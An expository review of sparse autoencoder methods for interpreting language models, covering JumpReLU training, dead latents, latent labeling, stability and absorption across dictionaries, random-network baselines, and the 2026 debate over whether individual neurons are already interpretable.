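JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to SAEs, allows the number to vary. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged:

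$$f_i = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i),\qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_0$$

Here $z_i$ is the pre-activation, $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\lVert f\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. In the pentagon, a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct codes of 1, 0 and 0. The penalty does not shrink the codes because it adds $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its strength.

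The remaining difficulty is how to train $\theta_i$. For a single input, a slight change in the threshold almost never affects the loss. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a higher threshold always switches the latent off on a few more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the gradient of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\;\big|\;z_i=\theta_i\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

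The last factor, $p_i(\theta_i)$, is the density of inputs whose pre-activation lies at the threshold. For those inputs, the first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error added by switching the latent off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that this removes. The threshold stops moving when the two are equal. During training, the method estimates the gradient from the few inputs in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

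Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU dictionaries with 131,000 latents reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK dictionaries at the same sparsity, and often slightly better. They also had five people rate 405 latents from 81 JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAE dictionaries. The Gated SAE, too, separates the decision to activate a latent from its strength. The raters found latents from all three designs about equally interpretable. The newer designs therefore improve reconstruction and sparsity, but there is little sign that their latents are easier to understand.

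### Latents that fire too rarely or too often

A latent whose code is zero on every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their dictionaries died. They also cite the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of its 34 million latents were alive.

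Earlier projects periodically gave dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues instead start each latent's encoder weights in its decoder direction, and they train the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations to rebuild the part of the activation that the live latents failed to rebuild. They add the error on this second task to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32, which gives the dead latents a gradient. With both measures, 7% of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

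Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, and TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries contain more of them than Gated ones do. They make up less than 0.06% of latents, or about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall and colleagues removed them entirely by penalizing latents that fire too often.

### The error term and measures of quality

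No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. The difference is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so every activation is the sum of a copy that the latents account for and a remainder that they do not:

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + e$$

In the second row of the table above, the error term is $(0, 0.87)$. The dictionary has a direction for the second feature, but nothing in the codes shows that the feature is present.

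To change one latent, researchers usually keep the error term. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues: run the encoder, compute $e$, replace the code $f_i$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add $e$ back. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the new activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

The edit changes the activation only along $d_i$. If the researcher passed on the edited reconstruction without $e$, the model would lose everything the SAE failed to capture, and any change in its output would combine the effect of that loss with the effect of the edit.

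Researchers judge a dictionary by how many latents it uses and how much it misses. The sparsity measure is the average $L_0$, the mean number of active latents per token. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation $\mu$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

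A small error can still matter if it affects something the model relies on. The third measure is therefore how much worse the model's next-token predictions become when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ during its run. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their dictionaries to preserve these predictions as well as the activations.

Papers have often reported the last measure as "loss recovered", on a scale where 0% corresponds to setting the activation to zero and 100% to leaving it alone. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor copy scores well, so Gao and colleagues prefer to compare the result with models trained using less compute. With the dictionary's copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

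Dictionary width, the number of latents $M$, affects all of these measures. With more latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately at the same $L_0$, and larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error to their GPT-4 dictionaries. It fit substantially better with a constant term, which represents the error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. With 32 active latents per token, they estimate this error at about a fifth of the error from always predicting the mean activation. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that a sparse dictionary can hardly capture.

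Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. A dictionary of unlimited width could assign a separate latent to every point in activation space and reconstruct each activation with one active latent, without finding any structure. Wider dictionaries tend to split broad latents into narrower ones, so there may be no correct width. McDougall and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

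### How latents get labels

Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but not a label for what it responds to. The simplest way to write one is to run the model over a large corpus, collect the passages where the latent is most active and look for what they have in common. With millions of latents, this is too much reading for people, so researchers have a language model do it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave Gemini Flash, a Google model, passages labeled with a latent's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it write a description of the latent. Gemini Flash then received the description and the same passages without the activations, and had to predict them. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries and, as a baseline, latents from an untrained SAE with random weights. The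 baseline latents scored much worse, but their average was clearly above zero, so a modest score is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model being studied has learned. Because the test reused the passages that had produced the description, the scores also don't measure whether the description holds for new text.

McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test. A language model writes a description of a latent, then sorts a shuffled list of passages into those where the latent fires and those where it does not. Latents that fire rarely tend to score higher.

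Both procedures can produce labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because it covers every passage where the unit fires, although the unit does not fire on most other uses of the word. In their terms, the label has high recall and low precision. They expect this to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Checking precision properly requires testing the label on large amounts of text where the latent does not fire.

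Labels based on a latent's strongest activations can also be too narrow. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it is most active on text about the bridge. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the paper, most of the latent's activations are unrelated to the bridge. An intervention that sets a latent to zero everywhere also removes its weak activations, which the label may not describe.

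Jørgensen and Hansen label latents with user-written tags rather than model-written descriptions. The tags come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they predict that a post has a given tag when the latent fires on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens, and they match latents to tags by a score that combines the precision and recall of these predictions. They discard tags with too few posts and latents with little influence on the model's output. The precision of these labels is easy to check, but a latent can only receive a label that already exists as a tag.

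### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes the activations at one site, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes the residual stream just before an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its latents describe what the MLP does with its input. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between latents in two transcoders are linear, and a researcher can calculate how much one latent contributes to another. Many transcoders also include a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents only have to model the nonlinear part. Crosscoders are designed for features that may be spread over several layers. They learn one set of latents for activations from several layers or several models, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer or model it helps to rebuild. Cross-layer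 transcoders combine the two ideas and predict the outputs of many MLPs together. McDougall and colleagues found that they needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction. Intervening on a single latent in a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder can mean changing several layers.

### From one layer to whole families of models

In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's abstract, the SAE split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of these latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. In June, Gao and colleagues presented an SAE with 16 million latents trained on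 GPT-4. They released their SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2, but only a viewer for the GPT-4 one, so outside researchers could read about its latents but not intervene on them.

The largest open collections cover more layers with fewer latents. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every model, with widths from 16,000 to 1 million latents and between 10 and 150 active latents per token, depending on the dictionary. It also includes crosscoders for all five models, each spanning four layers, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. For the chat versions of the models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries on the models' own replies to user prompts. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has nevertheless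 made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

Each of these dictionaries is specific to one model, and researchers have to train and label a new one whenever the model changes. *SharedSAE* (September 2026) proposes a single dictionary for several language models that differ in width, architecture and tokenizer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share the same latents, so a latent's description could in principle apply across models. To add another model, researchers keep the dictionary frozen and fit a new encoder and decoder for that model.

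## Whether latents are stable units of the model

A latent belongs to a dictionary, and researchers can train many dictionaries for the same model. To count as a unit of the model itself, a latent would have to meet four conditions. It would also appear in another dictionary trained on the same activations. It would not split into several latents or merge with others in a dictionary of a different size. It would fire wherever its label applies. And the same procedure would not produce equally convincing latents from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have tested all four conditions, and each condition has some latents that fail it.

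### Retraining the dictionary

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, and shuffling them doesn't change what the dictionary computes. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

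Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared between the Llama dictionaries. They also trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. These shared 42% of their latents. After seven more dictionaries were added, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the fitted trend for this share levels off above zero. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the loss function.

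Some latents without a counterpart in the other dictionary are still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. They call the 52% of latents that recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries stable, and the 10% that recurred in at most 5% unstable. The difference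 between 75% here and 42% in Pythia probably comes from the model, layer and dictionary size. Both groups found that the matching rule made little difference.

The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions were much more likely to mention phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random sets of stable or unstable latents, with four times as many unstable ones to make up for the difference in firing rate. Removing unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, while removing stable ones did much more damage. This is reassuring about dictionaries as a whole, but less so for someone who wants to intervene on one particular latent, because a rare latent can still matter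 for a given question.

The share of unstable latents fell as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but it levelled off at about 8%.

### Subspaces recur where single latents do not

When a latent is missing from a second dictionary, the information it carried may still be there. Suppose several features lie in the same plane of activation space. A dictionary with only a few latents for that plane can place them at many different angles and reconstruct the activations about equally well, so the angles depend on its starting weights. Dictionaries trained from different starting weights would then represent the same plane with different latents.

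Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether latents can differ between dictionaries. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in one plane, and trained several dictionaries on sums of eight features at a time. Every dictionary recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared across dictionaries only about a quarter of the time.

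The pattern was similar in the GPT-2 dictionaries, where the decoder directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable ones, about 60% of the layer's total compared with 80%. The main directions among one dictionary's unstable latents also described another dictionary's unstable latents well. But a subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions is still very large and much less specific than a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way. The result is still consistent with evidence that models represent some properties in several dimensions at once.

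### Predicting stability from a single dictionary

Training dozens of dictionaries to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether one dictionary is enough to predict them. They trained three TopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Pythia 70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. They fitted a classifier to six statistics that can be computed from a single dictionary, including how often a latent fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, and neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the ten nearest directions in the same dictionary.

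Lim and colleagues report accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The classifier reached 0.869 with all six statistics, 0.816 with crowding alone, and 0.610 with firing frequency alone. Crowded latents were more stable, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that every dictionary would have to find an isolated direction, whereas latents in a crowded region would have room to rotate.

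They suggest that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every dictionary to spend many latents on. Two checks count against a less interesting explanation, that crowded regions offer so many directions that a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold by landing near the wrong one. First, matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation close to zero. Second, randomly rotating one dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, reduced the prediction to chance.

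The finding can be consistent with the idea that unstable latents share a smaller subspace, even though that ought to crowd them. The GPT-2 dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than stable ones, roughly 1,600 against 8,600, so each unstable latent had more room even in fewer dimensions.

The classifier also works on models it was not fitted to. Fitted to Pythia 70M, it scored 0.819 on a Pythia model twice as wide, close to the 0.831 scored by a classifier fitted to that model's own latents. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the score to 0.772. All the dictionaries saw the same data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Raising the TopK setting from 64 to 256 active latents per token reduced the share of stable latents from 64% to 3%, partly because most latents in the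 dictionary with 256 had died. Lim and colleagues did not test whether matched latents also play the same causal role.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

A latent can recur in every dictionary of one size and still split into several latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, one for tokens starting with a capital L and one for tokens starting with a lowercase l. They don't see this as much of a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and researchers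 can use them as a pair.

They are more worried about absorption, where a latent seems to track a general property but fails to fire on some inputs that have it because a more specific latent fires instead. In one Gemma dictionary, a latent detects tokens that start with S with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word fires instead.

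Chanin and colleagues showed that the "short" latent carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a similarity of 0.12 with a probe trained to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. They prompted the model to name the word's first letter and compared the correct letter's score with the average score of the others. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

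Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let both be present at strength 1. Every token with $c$ also has $p$. The dictionary can represent the token in two ways:

| | Latents active on "short" | Codes | Sum of codes | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $p$ and $c$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | $p + c$ |
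| Absorption | $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | $p + c$ |

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses fewer latents and has a smaller sum of codes, so it scores better under either kind of penalty. The encoder only has to switch off the "starts with S" latent for this word. Chanin and colleagues trained a small dictionary on four artificial features and saw this happen when one feature appeared only together with another. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all four correctly.

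In the second arrangement, the "starts with S" latent is already at zero on the word "short", so ablating it has no effect there. Ablating the "short" latent removes information about both the word and its first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The researchers' measure probably underestimates the rate, since it counts only cases where one latent clearly dominates and the main latents are completely inactive. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. Spelling is only one kind of hierarchy, so the rate for properties such as deception or bias could be quite different.

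Latents in larger dictionaries can also merge. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for blue alone.

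Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a GPT-2 SAE can be broken down into smaller parts. They trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions, treating each direction as an activation. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked that latent's description from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

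The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the smaller set misses much of what is in these latents. A later layer can also read a direction that is a sum of others, and the model may well retrieve facts about Einstein from the whole combination.

Leask and colleagues' other experiment shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. They took latents from a larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in a smaller one and added them to it, which improved its reconstruction on average. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They studied two fairly small language models and are unsure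 whether canonical units exist at all.

### Latents that stay silent where their label applies

Absorption is one reason a latent fails to fire where it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures such failures whatever their cause. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. They did not use labels, because a latent can fail a label-based test either because the label is bad or because the latent is unreliable.

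In a Gemma dictionary with a million latents, most of the latents tested scored well. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that look easiest to interpret miss at least half of the texts they should respond to. Human raters also judged passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, without being told which ones had failed to activate the latent. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent, so the failures were not due to poor writing.

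Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. The same trend appeared in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to avoid problems of scale. These averages may overstate sensitivity, because they exclude any latent that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of its own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample for the million-latent dictionaries.

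Ablating a latent changes nothing on the texts where it fails to activate. If a "harmful request" latent has a sensitivity of 0.5, ablating it removes it from only half of the harmful requests of the kind it was supposed to cover.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network should not contain learned features, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a different random baseline, in which the language model was trained and the SAE was not.

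Heap and colleagues scored each latent's description by having a language model use it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. In many settings, the scores and reconstruction errors for networks with random weights were close to those for trained networks. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the description scores fell almost to chance.

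This is probably because language is already sparse before a network processes it. A random network still turns the word "watermelon" into much the same activation pattern every time, and few texts contain the word. An SAE can therefore find a latent for it, and a language model can describe that latent accurately. The latent is real, but it reflects a property of the text. Heap and colleagues show that multiplying sparse data by a random matrix preserves its sparse structure, and they give some evidence that random networks make that structure more pronounced.

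In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random ones they mostly responded to only one or a few. In the January 2026 revision, Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. They argue that a high average score for descriptions cannot show that SAEs learn something extra.

Retraining the dictionary and checking which latents recur is a more discriminating test than scoring their descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, though some latents' descriptions still scored highly. The reason isn't obvious, since one would expect a latent that merely tracks a word to recur as well. Still, a convincing description is better evidence when the latent also recurs in a second dictionary.

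### Better dictionaries or lower expectations

This instability may be due to particular SAE designs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the type of SAE makes a large difference to how many latents recur for GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width. HierarchicalTopK, one of the types they compared, is a version of TopK that trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
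|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $L_1$ penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The oldest design is the most stable and the least accurate. JumpReLU is slightly less accurate than TopK and has a third as many unstable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to avoid the trade-off by pooling the latents of several dictionaries. They removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained more stable latents. The method requires several complete training runs, and the final round of training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Other proposals include tying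 the latents to examples in the data and arranging them in a fixed order of importance.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues go further in a paper that Lim and colleagues use as their starting point, arguing that the field should treat consistency between training runs as a goal in its own right. Consistency is easy to measure, and the random-network result suggests it reflects something real. But it can't be the only goal, because principal components are usually consistent too and are a poor guide to features in superposition. Absorption also lowers the training loss, so dictionaries trained from different starting weights may well learn the same absorbed latents.

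Other researchers accept that latents are not the model's own units and ask only that they be useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary widths and keeping the one that best suits the task.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this view in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They scored how well a single unit separates a set of concepts, from 0 if its activations have the same distribution for every concept to 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On texts from 14 topic classes, neurons of Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.405, and the latents of a 65,000-latent dictionary averaged 0.680. The score may favour latents somewhat, because any unit that fires for only one concept gets 1.

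They then tried to make the model lose one concept while keeping the others, and compared interventions on latents with the same interventions on neurons. Methods that weaken units selectively nearly always worked better on latents. One that reduces each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept did better on latents in 38 of 40 comparisons, and another did better in all 40. Setting the chosen units to zero, the bluntest intervention, did better on latents in only 19 of 40, so the advantage of latents over neurons depended on the kind of intervention.

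### Repeating an intervention with another dictionary

Suppose a researcher reports that raising latent 4,112 makes a model more polite, and a colleague wants to check this using their own dictionary. The index 4,112 identifies that latent only in the original dictionary. If the researcher publishes the decoder direction and the amount added, the colleague can add the same vector to the same layer without a dictionary. To repeat a clamp, the colleague also needs the encoder weights and any threshold.

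Repeating an edit with the same decoder direction shows that the effect is real, but not that another dictionary would contain a matching latent. Even a latent that counts as a match can affect the model differently. If its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the original, adding it at strength 1 moves the activation by 0.7 along the original direction and by 0.71 perpendicular to it. At 0.79, the average similarity of best matches in Lim and colleagues' Pythia 70M dictionaries, the perpendicular part is still 0.61. The model's response to that part could be small or large, and can't be predicted from the similarity alone.

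The colleague should therefore check that the two latents fire on the same tokens, then intervene on both and compare the changes in the model's output. If the second dictionary is wider, one latent may match a group of latents in it, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. Ablating a general property may require ablating dozens of specific latents that have absorbed it, each of which also carries other information. For an unstable latent, the match might be a set of latents that span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the geometry of such sets but did not intervene on them.

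Failing to find a match weakens the claim that the latent is a part of the model that anyone studying it would find, but it does not refute the original result, because the vector still had its effect in the model.

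## Neurons, subspaces and curved surfaces as alternatives to latents

A neuron is part of the model and does not depend on a dictionary. It has the same index for everyone who downloads the weights, which makes an intervention on it much easier to repeat. Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, but in 2026 several groups argued that this had been too hasty. Other researchers think a single direction is too small a unit for a property that takes up several dimensions or lies along a curve.

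### Circuits made of neurons

An MLP computes a list $h$ of neuron activations, several times longer than the residual stream's list, and then multiplies it by a matrix to get the update that it adds to the residual stream. Neuron $v$ contributes $h_v w_v$ to this update, where $w_v$ is its column of the matrix and is the same for every input. Setting the neuron to a chosen value $a$ therefore changes the residual stream to

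$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (a - h_v)\,w_v$$

This has the same form as an edit to one latent, with $w_v$ in place of the decoder direction. It has no error term because the neurons account for all of the MLP's output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and the gap between the two scores is the measure $m$. A circuit $C$ is a set of units that is supposed to be enough for such a task. To test one, they left its units alone and set all the others to their average activation over a dataset (mean ablation). The circuit's faithfulness is

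$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit ablated. If the whole model favours the right verb by 5 points, the fully ablated one by 1 and the circuit by 4.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else running, which should do about as much damage as ablating everything.

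They chose the units by attribution. For each unit, they multiplied the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by the gradient of $m$, and averaged the products over 300 sentence pairs. They kept the units with the highest scores and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the matrix multiplication, where the axes have no special status. Circuits built from the activations before the multiplication were about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for a given prompt, closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, then scored close to perfectly on both tests. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons carried out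 the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

These results are compatible with those of Fereidouni and colleagues, who found that latents separated topics much better than neurons did. Circuit size measures how many units one behaviour needs, while topic separation measures how exclusive each unit is. For example, a neuron can be essential to a small circuit for verb agreement and still do something else on texts about baseball. An intervention meant to change only one thing needs exclusive units.

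### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are close to exclusive. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that first persuaded the field, himself included.

The best-known of these is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he notes that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. He could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data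 the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, then to inputs related to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the neuron after training will find an arbitrary mixture. Under superposition, by contrast, the inputs would be unrelated, and a researcher would learn nothing from the grouping.

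In recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign can have its own function, so Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. The figure was 1.7% in 2023, when he worked on the same model at OpenAI.

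The rise from 1.7% reflects a change of standard as well as better tools. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron and then scored it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that only just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest behaviour. Requiring a neuron to have one main meaning is a much looser standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen, which is also a different model. Cammarata himself says that the share depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

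Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. How loose the definition can acceptably be depends on what the neuron is used for. V shapes may well function as one property in the network, but a researcher who silences the neuron to change how the model processes cats will also change how it processes cars.

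Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Examining one neuron at a time would not reveal this, and neither would an ablation on prompts where the two never fire together.

### What happens when someone changes neurons

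In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) intervened on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero at each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The researchers also traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though they accept that some are polysemantic.

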